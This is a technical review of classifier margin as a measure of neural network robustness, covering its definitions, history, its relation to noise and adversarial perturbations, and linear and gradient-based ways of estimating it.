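# Classifier margin as a measure of neural network robustness, and how it is estimated

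## What is the margin of a classifier?

The margin of a classifier is the distance from data points to its decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted label changes. Researchers usually average this distance over a test set and use the result as a measure of robustness, because points farther from the boundary keep their predicted label under larger disturbances. If the boundary is flat, a short formula gives the distance. A neural network's boundary is generally not flat, so researchers have to estimate the margin, and the estimate depends partly on the method.

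### Regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input is a list of numbers, which makes it a vector $x$, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels and so is a point in 784 dimensions. A neural network passes this point through many layers of simple operations with adjustable weights and ends with one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$ for $c$ classes, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one:

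$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k} f_k(x).$$

A further step usually turns the logits into probabilities. It keeps their order, so the label depends on the logits alone.

The geometry is easiest to see when each input consists of only two numbers. Every possible input is then a point on a plane, and colouring each point by its predicted label produces a map. All the points of one colour form the decision region of that class, which may consist of several separate pieces. The borders between regions together form the decision boundary. On a border, two classes tie for the highest logit, and a tiny step to either side settles the label. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) uses the map and the scores interchangeably to describe a classifier, but the map contains less information because many different sets of scores produce the same borders.

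A perturbation is a vector $r$ that moves a data point from $x$ to $x + r$, and a norm measures its size. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a perturbed input whose label changes even though the perturbation is too small for a person to notice.

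Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, whose logits are the first and second coordinates of the input. The label is A when the first coordinate is larger, and the decision boundary is the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal. The point $(5, 3)$ lies in region A. Adding the perturbation $(-1, +1)$ moves it to $(4, 4)$, which is on the boundary, and no shorter perturbation reaches it. The Euclidean size of this perturbation is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, but its $\ell_\infty$ size is 1, since neither coordinate moves by more than 1. The distance to the boundary therefore depends on the norm. Distances in this report are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

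### The input margin

The input margin of a point $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label:

$$\Delta(x) = \inf \{ \|r\| : \hat{y}(x + r) \neq \hat{y}(x) \}.$$

The margin has several names. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced the best-known method for estimating it, calls it the robustness of the classifier at $x$. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) calls it the instance-specific margin and defines it as a distance to the boundary. Wu and Yu state as a proposition that the two definitions agree, and the proof is short.

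Take any perturbation $r$ that changes the label, and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x + r$. The walk starts inside the region of $x$ and ends outside it, so somewhere on the way it crosses a border, at a point no farther from $x$ than $x + r$ is. Hence no label-changing perturbation is shorter than the distance to the boundary. In the other direction, go to the nearest border point. Points with a different label lie as close to it as one likes, so a perturbation that goes there and a hair beyond changes the label. The smallest label-changing perturbation can thus be neither shorter nor longer than the distance to the boundary. (The hair is why the formula has an infimum, the greatest lower bound, where one might expect a minimum. On the border itself the classes tie, and the old label may still win.)

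Papers differ on whether a perturbed input must remain valid, for example by keeping every pixel value within its allowed range. Wu and Yu count only perturbations that meet this condition, but the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not require it. Excluding some perturbations cannot make the smallest remaining one smaller, so the margin with pixel limits is at least as large as the margin without them.

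The distance $\Delta(x)$ does not depend on the true class of $x$. A misclassified point also has a distance to the boundary, but for such a point a large distance is undesirable. Wu and Yu therefore define the margin of a labelled point as $+\Delta(x)$ if the prediction is correct and $-\Delta(x)$ if it is wrong. They interpret the size of a negative margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that would correct the prediction. This is true for two classes, but with more than two, the nearest boundary may lead into another wrong class, and correcting the prediction may then require a larger perturbation.

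### From one point to a data set

Each point in a data set has an input margin. Two common ways to summarize these margins as a single number are the minimum margin, which is the smallest of them, and the average margin, which is their mean. Four points are enough to show the difference for the toy classifier.

| Point | True class | Predicted class | Signed input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | A | A | +1.41 |
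| (7, 1) | A | A | +4.24 |
| (1, 5) | B | B | +2.83 |
| (4, 3) | B | A | −0.71 |

Wu and Yu take the minimum over the signed values, so the single misclassified point makes the minimum margin −0.71; without that point it would be 1.41. For the average, they drop the signs and take the mean distance, which is 2.30 rather than the 1.94 they would get with the signs. A misclassified point deep inside the wrong region therefore raises their average as much as a correctly classified point at the same distance would.

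The minimum margin depends on one point, usually an atypical one, while the average depends on all of them and most heavily on those far from any border. Moving $(7, 1)$ out to $(17, 1)$ leaves the minimum unchanged and raises the average from 2.30 to 4.07. Wu and Yu observed that the two can move in opposite directions while a network trains, and they consider the average more informative about robustness. One reason to prefer the average is that a single ambiguous digit in a test set of thousands can determine the minimum.

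Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a third summary. They divide each distance by the Euclidean norm of the input itself and then average over the test set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat{\rho}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\hat{r}(x)$ is the perturbation that their algorithm finds. The result is a proportion. They report about 0.2 for a small network on MNIST, which means that the perturbation is on average a fifth as long as the image vector. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, the figure is 0.0019, or about one part in five hundred. Raw distances would be hard to compare across these two cases, because a photograph has far more pixels than an MNIST digit and its vector is correspondingly longer.

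Dividing by the length of the input makes the margin depend on where zero lies on the pixel scale, which does not affect the distance to the boundary. In the toy example, the normalised margin of $(5, 3)$ is 0.24. Adding 100 to both coordinates of every input leaves the boundary on the diagonal and the distance at 1.41, but reduces the normalised margin to about 0.01. Two papers that centre their pixel values differently could therefore report very different proportions for what is in effect the same network. A normalised average is also not a distance, so it cannot be compared with an unnormalised one.

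### Where the idea comes from

The margin is much older than the concern about adversarial examples. It goes back to the perceptron, a two-class linear classifier of the 1950s. Whenever the perceptron misclassifies a training point, it corrects its weights by adding or subtracting that point, depending on the class. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that the corrections eventually stop if some choice of weights classifies every point correctly. He assumed that all points clear a positive threshold, but did not call it a margin. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, credit him with the first margin-based bound for the algorithm and state it in modern terms. If a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes, with every point at least $\rho$ from the boundary and at most $r$ from the origin, then the perceptron makes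 at most $r^2/\rho^2$ corrections.

The proof bounds the length of the weight vector from below and above. The weights start at zero, and each correction moves them by at least $\rho$ in the direction perpendicular to the good boundary, so after $M$ corrections the length is at least $M\rho$. A correction happens only when the current weights misclassify an input, so the added vector points away from them and raises the squared length by at most $r^2$. After $M$ corrections the length is therefore at most $r\sqrt{M}$. Together these give $M\rho \leq r\sqrt{M}$, or $M \leq r^2/\rho^2$, so halving the margin quadruples the number of mistakes the bound allows.

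The quantity $\rho$ is a minimum margin, since the point with the smallest margin determines it. A perceptron stops at the first separating boundary it reaches, while a support vector machine chooses the one with the largest gap between the two classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, call this boundary optimal and date the idea to 1965. Only the few training points at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. Cortes and Vapnik use "margin" for the full width of the gap, which is twice the minimum margin defined above, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

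Cortes and Vapnik wanted a wide gap because they expected it to give high accuracy on new data, not for robustness to tampering. Their distances also need not be distances between inputs. To obtain curved boundaries, support vector machines map the inputs into a feature space with many more dimensions and draw a flat boundary there, an approach that builds on *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992). The machine then widens a gap between features. Yan and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in neural networks, where several methods enlarge a margin in the last layers. Because the layers in between stretch and squeeze distances, a large margin among the features does not ensure a large one among the inputs.

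Szegedy and colleagues returned to measuring distance in the input space. They looked for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that would give an image a chosen target label while keeping its pixels within their limits. This measures the distance to one particular class region, which is at least as great as the distance to the nearest decision boundary. They also reported the average size of these perturbations, per pixel and over training images. Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dropped the target label and averaged over a test set, or over the validation images for ImageNet.

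### Distances and scores

"Margin" often also refers to the logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. Confusing this difference between two scores with the input margin, which is a distance between two inputs, leads to mistakes. The distinction is much the same as the textbook one between the "functional" and the "geometric" margin.

At the point $(5, 3)$ the toy classifier has logits 5 and 3, so the logit margin is 2. Multiplying all logits by 10 makes them 50 and 30 and raises the logit margin to 20. The boundary doesn't move, because the multiplication preserves ties and the order of the scores. The nearest boundary point is still $(4, 4)$, and the input margin is still 1.41. But the softmax function, which is normally used to convert logits into probabilities, gives class A 88% before the multiplication and more than 99.9999% after it. Scaling the logits can therefore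 bring a classifier's confidence close to 100% without making it more robust.

The same holds for a network of any depth. Multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by 10 makes every logit ten times larger but leaves every distance unchanged. Novikoff had already noticed this effect in his perceptron theorem, where a large enough multiple of any correct set of weights exceeds any given threshold. This is why definitions of the margin for linear classifiers divide the score by the length of the weight vector. Wu and Yu note that the distance then depends only on the direction of the weights.

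Computing the logit margin takes only a single run of the network. In the toy classifier, the logit margin also ranks the points correctly by distance to the boundary, since every distance is the logit margin divided by the same $\sqrt{2}$. A neural network has no such constant, because its scores may change steeply around one input and slowly around another. Two points may therefore have equal logit margins even though one is much closer to the boundary.

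There is also no general formula for the distance itself. The decision region of a linear classifier is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and the distance to its nearest face is easy to compute. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that the regions of a non-linear classifier are no longer polyhedra, and the nearest border point may lie in any direction. Wu and Yu describe the exact computation for deep networks as NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time as networks grow.

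## Why do larger margins go with robustness, and to which perturbations?

By definition, a perturbation smaller than the input margin $\Delta(x)$, measured in the same norm, cannot change the label.

On a data set, robust accuracy at size $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to that size. This equals the share of inputs that it classifies correctly with a margin greater than $\epsilon$. If training enlarges every margin without changing any prediction, robust accuracy cannot fall. A correlation between margins and this kind of robustness therefore relates two measures of the same quantity.

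A Euclidean margin gives a much weaker guarantee against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$, and the values usually run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by up to $e$ can have a Euclidean length of $e\sqrt{d}$, or about $55e$. A Euclidean margin of 0.1, which is roughly typical of an ordinary network on these images, therefore rules out label changes only for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations below 0.0018, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The true $\ell_\infty$ margin may be anywhere from 0.0018 to 0.1.

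By definition, some perturbations longer than the margin change the label, but others may not. Most disturbances that arise without an adversary are much longer than the margin, and whether they change the label depends on their direction and the shape of the boundary.

### Random noise at a flat boundary

Consider a flat boundary at distance $\Delta$ from $x$, and call the direction perpendicular to it the normal. A step of length $s$ at an angle $t$ to the normal brings the point closer to the boundary by $s\cos t$. It reaches the boundary when $s\cos t = \Delta$. Counting steps both forwards and backwards along the same line, the distance is

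$$s = \frac{\Delta}{|\cos t|}.$$

In the toy classifier of the previous section, the shortest path from $(5, 3)$ to the diagonal has length $\sqrt{2}$. Lowering only the first coordinate moves the point at 45 degrees to the normal, so it takes a step of 2 to reach the diagonal.

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary. The cosine of its angle to the boundary's normal is the component of a random unit vector along that normal. The squares of the vector's $d$ components add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The distance to the boundary along a random line is therefore about $\Delta\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.1, this is about 5.5. A random perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by about 0.1, which is visible as grain, while the shortest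 label-changing perturbation changes each by about 0.0018.

Distances vary widely around this typical value. Half of all random lines reach the boundary at a distance greater than 8.2, but one in twenty reaches it before 2.8. The mean distance is infinite because lines almost parallel to the boundary reach it extremely far away, if at all.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Only the component along the normal matters at a flat boundary, and this component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The label changes if the component exceeds $\Delta$ on the side of the boundary, so

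$$P(\text{label changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ the result is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. The noise vector is about 2.8 long, 28 times the margin, and still leaves the label unchanged in almost 98% of cases. Doubling the margin to 0.2 cuts the error rate to about 0.003%. For flat boundaries, then, a larger margin does bring robustness to noise, and the gain is steep.

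The formula also converts an error rate in noise into a distance to the boundary. Randomised smoothing, a method for proving lower bounds on that distance, builds on a related argument. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$. Its boundary must lie at distance 0.23. A typical noise vector would be shorter than that in three dimensions, at 0.17, but for CIFAR-10 it is much longer, at 5.54. On this account, an ordinary error rate in noise is enough to imply tiny adversarial perturbations when the dimension is high, even if the boundary is not strange.

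### Networks with curved boundaries

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps to increase the network's loss, the error score that training minimises. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line that the flat model predicts. The search can overestimate the distance to the nearest error, and it did not extend beyond a distance of 1, so the noise levels were compared with upper bounds on the margin.

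The network that deviated most from the line was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. Its nearest errors were farther away than expected from its error rate in noise. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both raised the margin and the tolerable noise level compared with ordinary training, but adversarial training raised the margin more, while training on noisy images raised the noise level more. A margin can therefore overstate a network's robustness to noise when the network has been trained against worst-case perturbations.

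The flat model can also fail badly on a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which under the flat model implies a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region. A search aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the estimate. But a search that allowed any class found an error at 0.024, where the label was "indri", a kind of lemur. The errors that noise produces most often therefore need not be in the nearest error region.

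Ford and colleagues use a result that holds for boundaries of any shape, though it concerns the noisy copies and not the clean image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier misclassifies a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no boundary with the same error rate keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy. The distances measured in five networks were already near the limit, so larger margins around noisy images require fewer errors in noise.

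Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a range of cases between random noise and the worst case. They pick $m$ directions at random and look for the shortest label-changing perturbation that combines only these directions. At a flat boundary, the part of the normal that lies in such an $m$-dimensional subspace has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the distance becomes

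$$\Delta_m \approx \Delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

When $m = d$, this distance is the input margin, and when $m = 1$, it is the distance along a random line, as before. It drops quickly as $m$ grows, and is down to ten margins when $m$ is one per cent of the dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 example, an adversary who can combine 31 random directions needs a perturbation of about 1, compared with about 5.5 for a single random direction. To demonstrate this, the three researchers perturbed an image using only copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. The words were invisible in the perturbed image, but they changed the network's label to "pineapple".

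A theorem extends the formula to boundaries whose curvature is small enough. Curvature is defined using the largest ball that touches the border between two classes at a given point and stays entirely on one side. If $R$ is the smallest such radius over all border points and both sides, the curvature is $1/R$. The theorem requires $R$ to be at least $5d/m$ times the distance to the border, for every class whose border is close enough to matter. With $m = d/100$, this is 500 times the margin. For a single random line through a CIFAR-10 image, it is more than 15,000 times the margin, or a radius above 1,500 if the margin is 0.1. The longest diagonal of the whole input space is only 55, so in that case the theorem covers little more than boundaries that are practically flat.

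The formula is more accurate than its condition might suggest. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on the small network LeNet with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks with ImageNet, for values of $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 for the MNIST digits. Both distances came from a search similar to DeepFool, so an error common to both would cancel in the ratio. In two-dimensional slices, the boundary also looked nearly straight, except where the borders of different classes met.

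Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, asked how far these results depend on the type of noise. Some noise is stronger in some directions than in others, for example because neighbouring pixels change together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of Gaussian noise and $n$ the unit normal of a flat boundary, the noise has variance $n^\top \Sigma n$ along the normal, and the earlier formula becomes

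$$P(\text{label changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{n^\top \Sigma n}}\right).$$

Random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the classification, as long as the noise has no special relation to the normal. This factor disappears if all the noise lies along the normal, which makes random noise about as harmful as an adversarial perturbation. The factor can also disappear when noise changes each value independently within fixed limits. It is of order $\sqrt{d}$ if the normal points in a random direction, but there is no such protection if the classifier depends on only one pixel.

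Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and estimated its margins with DeepFool. After they fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier, the predictions matched the noise that VGG-19 tolerated across a wide range of $\ell_p$ norms. The same estimate correctly predicted that most images keep their label when rounded to 3 bits (eight levels). The predictions were less accurate when they added noise only to nearly white pixels. They had expected the tolerable noise to be between half and twice $\sqrt{d}$ times the margin, but images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more. Their explanation is that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise no longer has a random orientation relative to the boundary.

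### Boundaries close by in many directions

The margin gives the distance to the boundary in the nearest direction, but not the number of directions in which the boundary is almost as near. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, keeping pixel values within the allowed range. They stopped the search after finding 50 such directions for every image.

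If the boundary were a single flat surface, an exact search would find only one direction, because any direction perpendicular to it would be parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, the search could find at most nine. Pixel limits and inexact searches can add a few more, but hardly dozens at short distances, so the boundary around these images must be curved.

The distance grows slowly as directions are added, and most of the growth comes in the first few. Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at several perturbation lengths for the first ten directions. Dividing each figure by the network's accuracy on unperturbed images gives the share of the 100 images that keep their label:

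| Perturbation length | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

In the ordinary network, a step of 0.5 in any of the ten directions changed the label of every image. In the adversarially trained network, most labels stayed the same after a step of that length, even in the direction where its decision boundary was nearest. Its perturbations became noticeable from about the twentieth direction, while those of the ordinary network were still hard to see at the fiftieth. A second, larger architecture showed a similar pattern, and the type of training affected the distances much more than the architecture did.

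The researchers also sampled 100 random combinations of the directions for each image to check whether the boundary was farther away between them. The distance usually changed smoothly, but in some images the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. They counted only boundary points within the allowed pixel range. In the ordinary network these could make up as little as 40% of the samples, so the reported distances leave out many directions in which no valid image reaches the boundary.

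The results for MNIST are less striking than those for CIFAR-10, although Paiton and colleagues call them largely consistent. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. In an ordinary network, a perturbation of length 2 changed the label of about 98% of the digits in the nearest direction but only about 5% in the tenth, so the nearest direction is much more of an exception for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

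Paiton and colleagues then measured the curvature at boundary points for 50 of the CIFAR-10 images. They trained the networks with smooth activation functions because the calculation needs second derivatives. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was flatter in adversarially trained networks, and flatter at points between two test images than at points between an image and its adversarial perturbation. They also tested the curvature formulas from two earlier works on a sphere, whose curvature is known, and the errors were often large, so older curvature figures may be unreliable.

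Their comparison of subspaces helps explain why the flat model succeeds despite these findings. The boundary bends much more within the subspaces that the search found than within random ones. Along a random line it can look almost flat, as it did to Fawzi and colleagues, even though it bends sharply in a few dozen directions. Those directions could still matter for noise, because Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a component about 0.35 long within any fixed 50-dimensional subspace, and most images change their label before 0.25 even in the tenth direction. Noise might then cause more errors than the margin alone suggests. However, noise also moves the image in the other 3,022 dimensions, while the samples of Paiton and colleagues stayed within the subspace.

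### Blur, weather and other natural corruptions

The standard test for natural disturbances is Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of common corruptions, with five levels of severity. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) sorts them into noise, blur, weather (such as snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (such as contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression). Only the noise group resembles the random noise in the formulas above. Fog or a change of brightness shifts many pixels in a coordinated way, in a direction that may be closely related to what the network has learned.

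Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to every value is a perturbation of length 5.5, the same as a typical noise vector at $\sigma = 0.1$. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, the label changes once the component towards the boundary exceeds 0.1, which happens at any angle to the normal below about 89 degrees. Even a slight dependence on overall brightness therefore decides whether the label changes, and the margin gives no information about that dependence.

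*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives an example in which one class consists of images with a vertical stripe and the other of images with a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class and very slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values and ignoring the stripes. Suppose the images have 3,072 values and the brightness offset is 0.0018. The margin is then $0.0018 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.1, and Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ changes 2.3% of labels, as before. But darkening an image of the first class by just over 0.0018 per value always changes its label. A second linear classifier with the same margin, but with weights that add up to zero, is equally robust to this noise, and no uniform change of brightness can change its label.

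Two classifiers with identical margins can thus respond to the same natural corruption in opposite ways. The margin alone cannot predict robustness to brightness changes or to any other corruption that shifts inputs in a particular direction. Margin could still correlate with robustness to these corruptions across trained networks, if training methods that enlarge the margin also happen to reduce sensitivity in those directions.

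Researchers differ on how far such a correlation extends. Ford and colleagues argue that work on adversarial robustness should be accompanied by better performance on realistic corruptions, though they also put this more cautiously, as an improvement on "some types". Their derivation and distance measurements concern Gaussian noise. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) states in its introduction, citing earlier work, that the two kinds of robustness do not necessarily transfer to each other.

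Experiments with R-Blur, a method that uses foveated images (sharp at one point and blurred around it), are consistent with a partial link between margin and robustness. At the greatest severity, R-Blur had the highest median accuracy in most categories of corruption, and its lead was especially large for noise. This evidence is only indirect, because R-Blur's training included Gaussian noise and accuracy under corruption does not measure the margin. There is good support for using the margin to predict robustness to unstructured noise, but only weak support for blur and weather.

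Rotations, shifts and changes of scale need a different margin. The 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues describes a method that allows only these transformations and measures how much an image must change under them before the classifier's label changes. By this measure, deep networks tolerate larger transformations than shallow ones, but fairly small deformations still cause errors on simple tasks. Corruptions without such a measure can be tested directly, and Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence against adversarial examples also evaluate it on a corruption benchmark.

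## How far is a point from the boundary of a linear classifier?

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. Its boundaries are flat, so the input margin can be computed exactly from the logits and the weights. Replacing the weights with a neural network's gradient in the same formula gives a quick estimate of the network's input margin.

### Two classes

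With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of the difference between the logits. For a linear classifier, this difference is $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The boundary is the set of points where $g(x) = 0$, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, because any two boundary points $x$ and $x'$ satisfy $w \cdot (x - x') = 0$.

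A perturbation $r$ reaches the boundary when $w \cdot r = -g(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot r| \leq \|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, so every such perturbation has a length of at least $|g(x)| / \|w\|_2$. A perturbation parallel to $w$ attains this minimum. The distance and the shortest perturbation are therefore

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_* = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

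The perturbation $r_*$ projects the point onto the boundary. In the toy classifier of the first section, $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. At $(5, 3)$, $g = 2$, so the distance to the boundary is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the perturbation is $(-1, +1)$, as before.

Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together leaves the distance unchanged, so support vector machines can fix the scale (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018, *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*). If the training points nearest to the boundary have $|g(x)| = 1$, the minimum margin is $1/\|w\|_2$, and maximising it means making the weight vector as short as possible.

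### Many classes

With $c$ classes, the logits are $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. A point keeps its label $\hat{y}$ as long as $f_{\hat{y}}$ is at least as high as every other logit. Each of these $c - 1$ conditions confines the point to one side of a hyperplane, and together they cut out a convex polyhedron. To leave it, a perturbation must break at least one condition, and the two-class formula gives the distance at which each one breaks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore take the smallest of these distances:

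$$\Delta(x) = \min_{k \neq \hat{y}} \frac{f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_k - w_{\hat{y}}\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the highest class score and the score of class $k$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink per unit of distance.

Suppose the runner-up's score is 1 below the predicted class's, and the weight difference between them is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The two classes tie at a distance of 1. A third class's score is 2 below the predicted class's, but its weight difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so it ties with the predicted class at a distance of only 0.4. The shortest perturbation to the boundary is therefore $(0.24, 0.32)$, at which point the runner-up's score is still 0.6 below the predicted class's. Checking only the runner-up would overestimate the margin by a factor of 2.5.

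Here the two weight differences point in the same direction, so the hyperplanes are parallel. Wherever the runner-up ties with the predicted class, the third class scores 3 higher than both, so the runner-up's hyperplane is not part of the decision boundary. Some of the $c - 1$ hyperplanes may therefore never touch the polyhedron, but the nearest one always does, because the straight path to it crosses no other hyperplane first.

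### Other norms

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is a special case of Hölder's inequality,

$$|w \cdot r| \leq \|w\|_q \, \|r\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm is dual to the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values. The argument for two classes still applies, so a perturbation must have an $\ell_p$ norm of at least $|g(x)| / \|w\|_q$ to reach the boundary.

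Some perturbation always attains this bound. If the limit applies to the largest change in any coordinate, the best strategy is to change every coordinate by the full amount, each in the direction that closes the gap. The gap then shrinks by that amount times the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes, the best strategy is to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight. For the three-class example, the results are:

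| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Distance to tie with runner-up | Distance to tie with third class | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 1/1 = 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 1/1.4 = 0.714 | 2/7 = 0.286 | (0.286, 0.286) |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The third class is the nearest in all three norms, but the nearest class can depend on the norm. A fourth class whose score is 2 below the predicted class's, with weight difference $(5, 0)$, would be at distance 0.4 in every norm. It would be as far away as the third class in the Euclidean norm, farther in $\ell_\infty$ and nearer in $\ell_1$.

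### One step with a network's gradient

A neural network has no fixed weights that lead from the input straight to the logits. Close to $x$, however, each logit behaves almost like a linear function whose weights are its gradient $\nabla f_k(x)$, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each coordinate. Putting gradients in place of weights gives the one-step estimate:

$$\tilde{\Delta}(x) = \min_{k \neq \hat{y}} \frac{f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_k(x)}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x)\|_q}.$$

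Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss on this estimate, and they credit Huang and colleagues (2015) with deriving it earlier and independently. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the Euclidean version by starting from a hyperplane that touches the boundary. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the estimate to the outputs of hidden layers to predict how far a network's accuracy drops between training and test data. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares training methods that rely on the estimate with methods that search for the boundary.

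This estimate is appealing because it takes little computation. One run of the network gives the logits, and one backward pass per competing class gives the gradients, so no search is needed. Many classes still require many backward passes, so Elsayed and colleagues considered only the highest-scoring competitor on ImageNet, and Brooks and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10. In the three-class example, this shortcut would return 1, while the full formula returns 0.4.

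### When the gradient changes on the way

The estimate is exact if the gradients stay the same all the way to the boundary. This can happen in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into many regions and is linear within each. According to a lemma in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), the estimate is exact if it is no greater than the distance from the input to the edge of its region. Beyond that edge the gradients may change, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be exact. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise requires the linear region around the input to be sufficiently large.

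If the gradient changes gradually, the error has a simple approximate form. Let $m$ be the predicted class's lead over a competitor and $a$ the rate at which the lead shrinks at first, as the point moves along the gradient. The one-step estimate is $d = m/a$. If the rate itself changes at the rate $\kappa$, the lead has shrunk by about $at + \kappa t^2/2$ after a distance $t$. At $t = d$ the first term alone uses up the lead, so the second term is the error in the score, and dividing it by $a$ converts it into a distance:

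$$\text{distance along the gradient} \approx d - \frac{\kappa d^2}{2a}.$$

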